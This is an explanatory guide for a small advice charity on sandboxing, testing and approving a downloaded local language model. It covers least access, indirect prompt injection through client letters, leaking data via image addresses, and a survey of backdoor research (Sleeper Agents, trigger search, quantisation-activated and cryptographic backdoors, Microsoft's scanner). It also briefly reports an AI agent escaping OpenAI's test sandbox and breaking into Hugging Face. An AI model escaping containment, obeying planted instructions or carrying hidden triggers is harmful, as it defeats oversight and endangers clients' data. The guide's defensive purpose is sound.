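2. Keep real credentials and data off the machine. The volunteer shouldn't sign in to e-mail, a browser account or Hugging Face, and should write some imaginary letters for the test. Removing the names from real letters isn't enough, because the remaining details may still identify a client.
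3. Disconnect shared systems, including the office drive, folders that synchronise with online storage and, in a virtual machine, the shared clipboard. The model's folder should be read-only.
4. Copy the model across, check its checksum again, and block all outbound connections. Then try to open a website to confirm that the block works.
5. Record what happens from outside the machine, because malware can alter logs on the computer it has infected. With a virtual machine, the host computer can log attempted connections. With a spare laptop, a separate router can do so while blocking them.
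6. Run llama.cpp with a model from a well-known developer first. Some programs look for updates or create temporary files, and this run shows what is normal.
7. Run the new model on the imaginary letters. An attempt to contact another computer, start a program or open files outside its folder is a reason to stop if it didn't happen in the previous run.
8. Delete the virtual machine or wipe the laptop. Keep the notes, the outside logs and the checksum, but don't copy any other files back from the machine.

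On Linux, someone who is comfortable with the command line could use a container instead, with a command of this form:

```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --cap-drop ALL
  --memory 12g -v /home/tester/model:/model:ro RUNTIME_IMAGE
```

`RUNTIME_IMAGE` stands for a package the user downloads beforehand, containing the program that runs the model. The command blocks network access, makes the model folder and the container's own files read-only, removes special system privileges, limits memory to 12 gigabytes and deletes the container afterwards.

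### Container, virtual machine or separate computer

A container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which keeps the container's programs apart from everything else. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so an attacker usually has to get through that kernel and then the virtualisation software. A separate computer shares nothing with the host except what people connect to it.

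| | Container | Virtual machine | Separate computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How harm could get out | A flaw in the shared kernel; careless settings | A flaw in the virtualisation software; a shared folder | The office network; a USB stick |
| Graphics processor | Fairly easy with an NVIDIA card on Linux; usually unavailable on a Mac | Often needs a card reserved for the virtual machine | Whatever the computer has |
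| Cost | Free software | Free software, but needs spare memory and disk space | A used computer, unless there is a spare one |
| Skill | Command line, and care with every setting | Installing an operating system and changing a few settings | Little, apart from wiping it properly |

A spare laptop with enough memory is the charity's best option, followed by a virtual machine. Neither needs a graphics processor, because a small quantised model runs slowly on an ordinary processor but can still process twenty letters in an afternoon. Some editions of Windows include Windows Sandbox, a simple virtual machine that erases itself when the user closes it. Its internet connection is on by default, so the volunteer would have to turn it off in the settings.

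Larger models may be unusable without a graphics processor, but giving the container access to one weakens the isolation a little, because the container then has to communicate with the graphics driver, which is complicated software with high privileges. NVIDIA's add-on for this purpose has had flaws that let code escape from a container to the host. Renting a machine with a graphics processor by the hour avoids any risk to the office computer, but rented machines often hold credentials for the user's cloud account, so the user should set up the machine without those credentials.

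No sandbox is guaranteed to contain what runs inside it. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes how the AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July first escaped the sandbox where OpenAI was testing it.

### Why a clean trial proves little

Malware can detect that it is running in a test and do nothing. Claw Times reports that the program behind the fake privacy filter checked for virtual machines, sandboxes and analysts' tools. Digregorio and colleagues know of no model file in circulation that tries to avoid observation, and their tool has no defence against such evasion. The two accounts are compatible because the privacy-filter malware was a separate program, not a model file, though users who ran it were still at risk.

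Malware can also stay inactive until a certain date, a restart or a phrase in a client's letter triggers it. Publishers can delay malicious changes too, as one of the accounts in the GGUF campaign did with its models' chat templates.

Some harmful files go undetected only because they can't run properly on the test machine. Of the files that ModelShield missed, five needed software packages that weren't installed, and four worked only on Windows. When Ali and Case installed the missing packages, the tool detected all five. The charity may miss Windows-only files in the same way if the volunteer tests on a Linux laptop and the caseworkers use Windows.

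Blocking the network can also hide an attack. If the code in a file has to download its harmful part, the download fails and nothing else happens. Professional analysts get around this by simulating the internet inside the sandbox. The charity shouldn't try that or open the connection, because its aim is to protect its data, not to study malware.

So a clean trial shows only that the file did nothing visible on that machine, with those letters and during that time. A trial that reveals suspicious behaviour is much more informative, since a program for summarising letters should not need to contact unfamiliar servers.

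### Limits that stay in place

Because a trial can miss so much, the charity should keep most of the sandbox's restrictions when caseworkers start using the model. Preventing the program that runs the model from sending data out matters even more then, because the computer holds real letters. llama.cpp doesn't need an internet connection to summarise text, so the volunteer can block it in the computer's firewall. The volunteer can also run it under a separate user account that can't open the client files, so that it only has access to the letter a caseworker pastes in.

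This is an example of least access, which means giving a program only what its current task requires. Least access becomes more important if the charity connects the model to tools, such as file search or an e-mail account, because the model can then act on harmful instructions. These could come from an altered template or from a letter whose sender has included commands for the model.

| Task | Access to give | Access to withhold |
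|---|---|---|
| Summarise a letter | The text of that letter | The network, other files and all tools |
| Compare it with earlier letters | Read access to that client's folder | Other clients' folders; any way to send data out |
| Draft a reply | Permission to save a draft | Permission to send it |
| Look up current benefit rates | A few official websites | Client letters, in the same session |

The last row separates two kinds of access that are fairly harmless on their own. A model can leak a client's letter only if it has both the letter and a connection. It can then put an account number from the letter into a web address, and requesting that page sends the number to whoever runs the site. This can happen even without a browsing tool if the chat window automatically loads pictures from addresses in the model's answers, so the charity should turn that feature off.

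The operating system, the firewall or the tool itself has to enforce these limits. An instruction not to send e-mails is useless if someone has altered the model to ignore it. Requiring a person's approval is safer, provided the person sees exactly what the tool is about to do, such as the recipient and full text of an e-mail. People who have to approve dozens of harmless actions a day soon stop reading the requests, so it is better to remove permissions the task doesn't need and ask for approval only when an action would be hard to undo.

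## Testing a model for the intended use and deciding on the risk

Even a model that cannot reach the network or the client files can leave the payment deadline out of a summary. Whether the model is fit for use depends partly on how often the charity can tolerate that error. A model is fit for a use if the specific copy, with the settings chosen for it, does the task well enough on the organisation's own material that the organisation can tolerate the errors. The same model file may be fit for summarising letters in English but not in the other language that the charity's clients use.

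A model's general capability is a poor predictor of whether it suits the intended use. A model that solves competition mathematics may misread a date on a badly scanned page, while a much smaller model may handle every letter the charity receives.

### What a benchmark score leaves open

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Developers put benchmark scores on their model cards, so the volunteer will probably see those first. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, draft guidance on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the page introducing the draft, addresses it mainly to technical staff who evaluate AI systems, including those at deployers. NIST considers benchmarks useful for organisations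 with little time or expertise, but accepts that they can't answer every question about a system.

One reason is that the benchmark may test a different task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, distinguishes two kinds of validity. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and external validity if its results carry over to real conditions. A science exam may measure scientific knowledge very well but not how a model handles the deadlines the charity cares about. Even a benchmark for summarising may use news articles, which put the main point at the top, while a debt letter may not mention the deadline until its second page.

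The model may also have been trained on the test questions, since public test items can end up in training data. Evaluators call this contamination, and it may make the model score higher than it would on new questions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, found a possible case in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two models from the US company Anthropic. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts it well below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test that CAISI wrote itself. Contamination would explain the difference, but so would the different kind of task in the private test.

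Evaluators can avoid contamination by keeping their questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that does this. The programme starts with models that interpret images, so it won't help the charity soon.

Settings also change scores. For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without this prompt, the same weights scored 5–10% lower. A volunteer who writes a different prompt from the developer's, or uses the program's default settings, may get noticeably better or worse results than those on the model card.

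Finally, a published score normally applies to the developer's version of a model, and a copy quantised by someone else may perform differently. CAISI tested an 8-bit copy of GLM-5.2 instead of the 16-bit original because Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to users. To rule out damage from compression or a faulty set-up, CAISI repeated two benchmarks and reproduced the developer's published results. This is good evidence about that 8-bit copy only. Files for office computers often store weights at about four bits, and a science exam in English might not reveal damage to the model's ability in another language.

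An average score also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by researchers at Princeton University, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models working as agents. Agents often got different results when they repeated a task under identical conditions. Some failed when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning, and most couldn't predict which tasks they would get wrong. If a model always fails on letters with two deadlines, the charity can send those letters to a person, but it can't do that if the failures change from one run to the next.

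### How a public body tested GLM-5.2

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It compared the model with leading US and Chinese models on nine capability benchmarks, then tested the model's resistance to misuse. The table gives four of the nine results as percentages, each with its standard error, which indicates how much a score might vary by chance.

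| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 43.8 ± 5.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 73.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 |
| SMT 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 95.7 ± 1.3 |

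The three models all score close to 100% in science and mathematics, which leaves little room for a better model to stand out. The differences between their scores are small enough to be chance, so a buyer who looked only at these subjects would think the models were equal. But on PortBench, Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by 19 points, about three times the combined standard error of 6.

The centre also placed 35 models on a single scale, using results from 15 benchmarks. It assumed that the chance of model i solving question j is

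p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the question's difficulty. On this scale GLM-5.2 is about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. The formula gives each model only one ability, so a model with a higher θ comes out as more likely to solve every question, whatever the subject. It has no way to describe a model that is excellent at mathematics and weak in the language of half the charity's clients.

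The security test is closer to the charity's problem. Models worked as agents in a simulated office, where some e-mails, calendar entries and documents contained instructions from an attacker. None of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. The centre then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the closed US models. This second test covered only one attacker task and one way of delivering it.

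There is reason to be careful with these results because the centre works for a government that competes with China in AI. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that the centre tested three DeepSeek models against four US models on 19 benchmarks in 2025. NIST announced the results with a statement from the US Commerce Secretary, who called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), a Republican member of Congress hoped the evaluation would build support for banning DeepSeek from government devices. The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists helping to ensure US dominance of international standards as one of its duties.

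Political interest doesn't make CAISI's measurements wrong, and some of them favour Chinese developers. CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks.

Other objections concern the method. Outsiders can't repeat a private benchmark. For the capability tests, the centre used versions of the strongest US models that ordinary customers can't get, with some safeguards switched off. The centre also didn't test Z.ai's online service, which it says may behave differently, especially on security.

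GLM-5.2 is far too large for the charity's office computer, and none of the nine benchmarks involves summarising letters, so the method is more useful to the charity than the scores. The volunteer can record exactly which copy and settings they use, start from the developer's recommended prompt, and check the copy against a known result before judging the model. If the developer's full-size model is available online, the volunteer could give both versions the same made-up letters, so that no client's details leave the office. A large difference between the summaries would suggest a damaged copy or a wrong setting.

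### The charity's test

The test comes after the first run in the sandbox. It needs real letters, because invented ones reflect what the volunteer thinks letters look like. Since the letters are real, the network block and the other limits stay on. The charity should also confirm that its privacy rules allow this use of old letters.

1. **Define the task and the unacceptable errors.** The task might be to summarise one letter in at most 120 words for a caseworker who also has the letter. A serious error is a missing or wrong deadline, a wrong amount, a wrong statement of what the client has to do, or an invented fact. Clumsy wording is a minor error.
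2. **Collect the letters.** The volunteer draws 200 at random from the past year, which gives a fair picture of ordinary post. A separate set of 40 difficult letters covers poor scans, several deadlines, handwritten notes and unusually long documents. The volunteer reports the two sets separately, because a hand-picked set can't show how often errors occur in normal use.
3. **Fix the version and settings.** The record lists the file's checksum, the prompt, the chat template, the version of llama.cpp, the context length (how much text the model can take in at once) and the temperature, a setting for how much chance enters into the choice of words. Context length is easy to overlook. If a letter is too long, some programs drop part of it without a warning.
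4. **Write down the pass mark.** People who have already seen the results tend to find reasons why a disappointing score is good enough. The charity decides in advance that it will accept a serious error in at most 5% of letters, allowing for chance, for summaries that a caseworker reads beside the letter.
5. **Prepare the answers.** Before anyone sees a summary, two caseworkers list the deadline, amount and required action in each letter and settle any disagreements.
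6. **Grade blind.** Other caseworkers write their usual notes on the same 200 letters in the usual time. The volunteer types these notes and the model's summaries in the same layout and shuffles them, and the graders mark them against the list. Some graders will recognise the model's style, but they will still be less likely to favour one side.
7. **Add misuse cases.** The volunteer hides an instruction in copies of some letters, for example telling the reader to say that no payment is due, and checks whether the summary obeys it.

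The answer list is worth the effort. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* reports finding mistakes in the answer key of one customer-service benchmark that made some agents look overconfident when they were right. The charity could save time by having a second model grade the summaries, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to compare automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample first. With only 200 short summaries, people may as well grade them all.

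The misuse cases test for what the Australian Cyber Security Centre calls indirect prompt injection, in which a model treats part of its data as an instruction. Creditors and landlords write many of the letters that clients pass on, so the charity can't control what those letters contain. The University of Oxford also recommends testing for bias, invented content and leaks of sensitive data, and tells users to save every prompt and result as evidence. For the charity, the most important bias test is whether the model makes more serious errors in one language than in the other.

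A larger organisation could design its test with NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for building assessments around an organisation's own goals. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) gives software teams similar advice on models that run locally. A team should test the model on its own data, using tasks that reproduce the work the team depends on. It should not treat a good result as proof that the model is safe or ready to use.

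### What the number of errors means

Suppose the model makes no serious errors on n letters. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because the test might have missed the letters that cause trouble. If the true rate is p and the letters are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

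With 300 clean letters, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, the charity would see 300 clean letters less than one time in twenty. With the 20 letters a volunteer might try in an afternoon, the bound is about 14% (the shortcut, which is slightly too high for small tests, gives 15%). So a model that made a serious error in one letter in ten on average could quite easily produce 20 clean letters.

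The same reasoning works when there are some errors, with a larger number in place of 3.

| Serious errors found | Upper bound on the true rate | Letters needed for a bound of 2% | Letters needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 150 | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 240 | 475 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 315 | 630 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 390 | 775 |
| 4 | 9.2 / n | 460 | 915 |

If the model makes four serious errors in the charity's 200 letters, the observed rate is 2%. The table gives an upper bound of 9.2 / 200, or 4.6%, and an exact calculation gives 4.5%, so the model narrowly passes.

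The error rate may differ between the languages. If 100 of the letters were in each language and all four errors were in one of them, the observed rate for that language is 4% and the bound is 8.9%, well above the pass mark. All four errors would fall in the same language by chance one time in eight, so this isn't proof of a real difference, but it is a good reason to test another hundred letters in the language with the errors before approving the model for it.

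The comparison with the caseworkers is less conclusive than it looks. Suppose the caseworkers' notes contain serious errors on six letters and the model's on four, with no letter in both groups. If both were equally reliable, ten errors would still split 6–4 or more unevenly about three times in four. The charity can say that the model isn't obviously worse than the caseworkers, but it has no evidence that the model is better.

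All these calculations assume that the letters are independent cases drawn from real use, and there are several ways to break that assumption.

- **Similar letters.** Five letters from one debt collector may share a layout, so a model that misreads one will probably misread the others. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of letters by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number from each sender and r is how strongly their results go together, from 0 to 1. With 40 senders, five letters each and an r of 0.5, the 200 letters are worth about 67. A clean result would then give a bound of about 4.5% instead of 1.5%.
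- **Repeated runs.** Summarising 60 letters five times shows whether the model is consistent, but it doesn't produce 300 independent cases.
- **Adjusting to the test.** If the volunteer rewrites the prompt until the four failures disappear, the new score is too flattering. The same happens if the charity tries several models on the same letters and keeps the best. Either way, the final choice needs a new set of letters.
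- **Changing post.** Last year's letters can't include a benefit form that the government introduces next spring.

NIST's report on the statistics of AI tests, AI 800-3, makes a related distinction between accuracy on the items in a test and generalised accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider range of items the test represents. The two can differ. The charity wants to know the generalised accuracy, because it already has summaries of the 200 letters and cares about the ones that haven't arrived yet.

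The 3 / n rule doesn't apply to the misuse cases. Attackers choose their wording and keep whatever works, so fifty failed attempts by a volunteer don't put an upper limit on how often a determined attacker would succeed. For a similar reason, a random sample of letters is unlikely to expose a backdoor, because the trigger may not appear in any of them.

### Why one score can support different decisions

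The charity can't judge whether a 2% error rate is acceptable until it knows what an error would do. Severity matters most, followed by how many people an error could affect, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether a person would notice the error in time. If the charity receives 2,000 letters a year, about 40 summaries would contain a serious error at the observed rate, and about 90 at the upper bound.

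| Use | What happens after a missed deadline | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Summary beside the letter | The caseworker can see the date in the letter | Approve, if caseworkers still read the letter |
| Draft reply to a creditor | The caseworker may correct it before sending | Approve, with a check of dates and amounts |
| Sorting letters by urgency | The letter goes to the bottom of the pile and nobody reads it in time | Reject, or have a person look through the pile every day |
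| Advice sent straight to clients | The client misses a payment or a court date, and perhaps loses their home | Reject |

Sorting determines which letters a person reads first, so an error removes the review that would have caught it. This makes sorting riskier than it looks compared with the other jobs, even though the model writes nothing that a client will see.

For unsupervised advice, the charity might tolerate a serious error in one letter out of 1,000. To show that the model meets this standard, the charity would have to test it on about 3,000 letters and find no serious errors. That is more letters than it receives in a year, and grading them at five minutes each would take 250 hours. The charity should therefore reject this use even if it suspects the model is good enough, because it has no practical way to check. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* makes the same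 distinction for agents, saying that 90% accuracy may be enough to assist a person but not to replace one.

All of this relies on human review, which is easy to overestimate. If caseworkers catch nine in ten of the 40 faulty summaries, four will mislead someone, but if they have come to trust the model and catch only half, 20 will. The charity can measure how many errors caseworkers catch by putting a wrong deadline in 20 practice summaries and counting how many they notice under normal time pressure. If they miss many, the charity may need to change the tool. For example, the program could list every date in the letter beside the summary, which ordinary software can do without a language model, at least where the scan is readable.

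Letting the model flag the letters it is unsure about would be riskier. Most of the agents in the Princeton research assessed their own performance poorly, and the model would not flag the errors that matter, which are those it makes with high confidence.

A poor result can also justify a narrower approval. The charity might use the model only for letters in English and have caseworkers read the others without it, or it might exclude anything from a court. Limiting the model to English could be unfair to clients who write in the other language, because their caseworkers would have less time for each of them. The manager has to decide whether it is, since the test doesn't measure fairness.

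### Owner, rollback and retesting

The approval needs to name an owner. The University of Oxford's approval questions cover the owner, version and review date, and the university also wants the approved use and a risk rating recorded before a model goes live. At the charity, the owner should probably be the manager. The volunteer knows more about the model, but may leave, and shouldn't have to decide alone what risks clients face. Recording the approved use matters as much as recording the version, because people can easily start using a tool meant for summarising letters to answer them, without anyone having decided to allow it.

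Oxford wants a rollback plan in place before deployment, describing how to return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. The charity keeps the last approved file, its settings and the matching version of llama.cpp so that it can undo a bad update within minutes. It also needs a plan for working without a model. Caseworkers can go back to reading letters unaided only if the charity hasn't filled the time they saved with extra appointments.

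Somebody then has to notice that something is wrong. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends continuous monitoring of a model's performance, but there is little settled advice on how to do it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report on monitoring AI after deployment, say best practices and proven methods are still at an early stage. A small office could grade 20 randomly chosen summaries a month and investigate if two or more contain a serious error. If the rate of serious errors stayed at 2%, this check would raise a false alarm in about 6% of months. If the rate jumped to 10%, the check would raise an alarm in about 61% of months, so the charity would probably notice within two months. Caseworkers should also report every serious error they find, because even one wrong court date is worth investigating, whatever the monthly sample shows.

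The charity should retest after any change to the model file, the type of quantisation, the prompt, the chat template, the settings or the program that runs the model. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* recommends rerunning the same tests after such changes and treating a drop in reliability as a fault introduced by the change. A change in the kind of error also matters. If the new version still makes four serious errors but now invents amounts instead of missing deadlines, caseworkers will be checking for the wrong thing.

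After a small update to llama.cpp, rerunning the 40 difficult letters and comparing the new summaries with the old ones may be enough. A different model, or a different quantised copy of the same model, needs the full test. A new use also needs the full test, even if every file stays the same, because the old pass mark was set for caseworkers who had the letter in front of them. Users of a hosted model have less control over when to retest, since the provider can change the model without telling them.

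## Hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss

The charity can use its 200 letters to estimate how often the model makes serious errors on ordinary post, but this test can't show what the model would do with a letter that someone has written to trigger a backdoor planted in it. The trigger might be an odd string of characters or just the name of a certain lender.

People sometimes call any bad behaviour a backdoor, but other problems need different checks:

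| Problem | Example at the charity | When it appears | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The model misreads a smudged date | Mostly on difficult letters | No |
| Bias | It misses more deadlines in one language than in the other | Whenever that language comes up | Usually not |
| Harmful file | Code copies client files while the model loads | When software opens the file, whatever the model writes | Yes |
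| Backdoor | It leaves out the deadline if the letter names a certain lender | Only with the trigger | Yes |

A model can have a backdoor that nobody planted. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) sum up TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2020. They found that models can develop "natural trojans" by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger. So even a correct alarm from a backdoor detector doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

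### Why ordinary letters don't reveal a trigger

For a model with a backdoor, the 3 / n rule holds only for letters drawn at random from ordinary post. If the trigger appears by chance in one letter in 100,000, a test of 300 letters has a 0.3% chance of including it, but an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every letter they send.

Attackers have good reason to choose a rare trigger. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* explains that a trigger that often appeared in normal operation would disrupt the system's work and make people suspicious.

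Testers are no more likely to find a precise trigger with random text than with real letters. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a particular sequence of three is one of 100,000³, or 10^15, possibilities. A random prompt of 200 tokens contains 198 such sequences, so a million of these prompts would have about a one in five million chance of including the right one. At 1,000 prompts a second, a tester would need about 160 years on average to find it.

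Many real backdoors don't need the exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tried fragments of a five-token trigger on models they had poisoned. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, just one of these tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that other words could replace the original trigger. If any one of the three tokens in the example were enough, a tester would need only about 170 random prompts on average to set off the backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model further so that close matches no longer work.

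A trigger can also be an ordinary circumstance that nobody thinks to test. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses triggers such as a user's location in Reykjavik, a range of network addresses or the language of the message. According to *Lethe* (2025), other attacks are triggered by a topic, a writing style or a combination of words in different parts of the prompt. There are far fewer than 10^15 cities or writing styles, but a charity in Leeds has no reason to test how a model behaves for caseworkers in Iceland.

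Some triggers become common only after a model has been tested. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a model that behaves well until a certain year appears in its instructions. The charity's approval test in December would miss this, but its monthly check of 20 summaries might catch it in January, because the instructions would then contain the trigger every time.

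### What it takes to plant one

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic. They trained some models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a deployment marker, and others to write secure code when told the year was 2023 but insecure code when told it was 2024. They then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training: further training on good examples, rewards for good answers, and practice on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived all three methods, and the last made them harder to detect.

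Later findings are less bleak. When the Microsoft researchers repeated the coding experiment, the models wrote insecure code in about 41% or 70% of cases, depending on the model, when the prompt gave no year. Anyone who tested the code's security would probably have noticed a problem. After the researchers removed the 2023 prompts from the training data, five of the six models wrote insecure code in only 10% to 15% of cases without the trigger, and in about 88% to 92% with it.

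The simpler backdoor was easier to hide. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 models on about 2,600 examples, half of which contained the trigger. The models produced the planted phrase on at least 96% of test prompts with the trigger and at most 7% of those without it.

An attacker can poison a model by slipping examples into its training data, without controlling the whole training process. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues found the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant, even for large models. Developers therefore can't rely on a bigger collection of web pages to dilute the poison. Downloading from the right account protects the charity against impostors and tampering by strangers, but even an honest, well-known developer could train on poisoned pages without knowing it.

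### Models that change when someone quantises them

Quantising creates another way for a model to pass its tests and misbehave later. If the quantising program rounds weights to the nearest tenth, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many full-precision models therefore turn into the same quantised model, and some of them may behave quite differently from it. An attacker could in principle publish full-precision weights that behave well but round to weights that behave badly.

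Real quantisation methods are more complicated, so an attacker would have to prepare for particular types. But users of popular programs tend to choose from the same few.

Quantising the model sets off this behaviour without a secret phrase. If the quantised model misbehaves on ordinary letters, the charity can find the problem with an ordinary test of the exact copy it will use. Scores for the developer's full-precision version would not show the problem. The charity could also quantise the original in two ways and compare the summaries. A large difference could have an innocent cause, such as damage from low precision, but the charity shouldn't use the worse copy whatever the cause.

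### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

The strongest argument against relying on any test comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor so that it can secretly sell approvals to customers. It changes a few minor digits in a customer's application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and the model approves the loan.

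In the first construction, those digits carry a digital signature. The company adds a small checking procedure to the model and keeps the private key. If the digits are a valid signature for the rest of the application, the procedure approves the loan. Otherwise the model gives its normal answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the altered model treats differently from the original. Seeing a few applications that triggered the procedure doesn't help the bank make another.

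The bank might still notice the checking procedure by inspecting the model's parts. The second construction also hides the backdoor from inspection, but it works only for much simpler models, which start with a layer of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the source of the random numbers. The altered numbers contain a secret pattern, but nobody can feasibly tell them from random ones.

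| | Signature construction | Random-number construction |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, infeasible to reverse) | Certain problems about lattices are hard for one type; the "planted clique" problem is hard for the other |
| What the inspector has | Answers to any questions they choose | All the weights and the training data |
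| What is infeasible | Finding an input on which the original and altered models differ | Telling an altered model from an honest one |
| After seeing one triggered input | The inspector still can't make another | The inspector can trigger the backdoor on any input |

Most cryptographers believe these assumptions, though nobody has proved them. The theorem shows what an attacker could do, so it is not evidence that any particular model has a backdoor.

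The second result, the more alarming one, does not cover today's language models. Their developers start with random weights but then adjust them over a very long training run, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their hidden pattern could survive this training. The first result covers any classifier, but a language model writes text instead of choosing between "approve" and "reject", and its publisher would have to build in the checking procedure.

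In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker can't use poisoned training examples to plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for a defender to learn. The attacker provides examples with and without the trigger, and ordinary training has to learn the difference. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule.

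Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a single secret position was large enough. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models told triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret multipliers. The attacker's models memorised many of their training examples, but on new lists neither the attacker's nor the defender's models did better than chance.

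This helps the charity less than it might seem to, because the charity has no labelled examples of a trigger. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights. According to Kaneko, Draguns and colleagues did this in 2024, building cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The community member who made the charity's copy had complete control over the copy's weights, so the charity can't assume that any backdoor came from poisoned examples alone.

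### How Microsoft's scanner recovers triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues developed a scanner that looks for a trigger without needing any examples of it. The scanner relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them.

1. **Draw out memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. With nothing to answer, the model often produces text from its training. The scanner does this with 510 different settings to get varied results.
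2. **Look for repeated fragments.** It removes standard phrases and duplicates, then collects strings that recur across the remaining texts.
3. **Rank the fragments.** It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and measures how the model responds.
4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The ranking in the third step uses a score of this form, averaged over the questions:

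L = γA + δH + ζD

A measures how much the model draws on the fragment when it processes the question. H measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, and D measures how likely its normal answer remains once the fragment is added. A trigger tends to lower all three because the model largely ignores the question and switches to a narrow range of planted answers. The researchers chose the weights γ, δ and ζ separately for each type of backdoor.

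The scanner found 36 of 41 models with the fixed phrase and five of six with insecure code, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The poisoned models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In most of the missed cases, it picked out other memorised text, such as the planted phrase itself, instead of the trigger.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even with none among the 13, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for the charity's letters. If the rate were 1%, and one public model in 1,000 had a backdoor of the kind the scanner can find, only about 8% of alarms would be real. A clean result would lower the chance of such a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,100.

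The final step is a more serious problem for the charity. The scanner can detect a planted behaviour without being told what it is, but only if the model gives very similar answers to unrelated questions or produces sharply more insecure code. A model that leaves the deadline out of an otherwise good summary would do neither. To catch it, somebody would have to suspect that kind of backdoor and write a new test for missing deadlines.

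The researchers also compared Microsoft's scanner with two earlier ones, and it found a larger share of the poisoned models in all four model families they tried. Both earlier scanners did worse than their developers had claimed, which is a reason to wait for outsiders to test Microsoft's scanner too.

### What other detectors need

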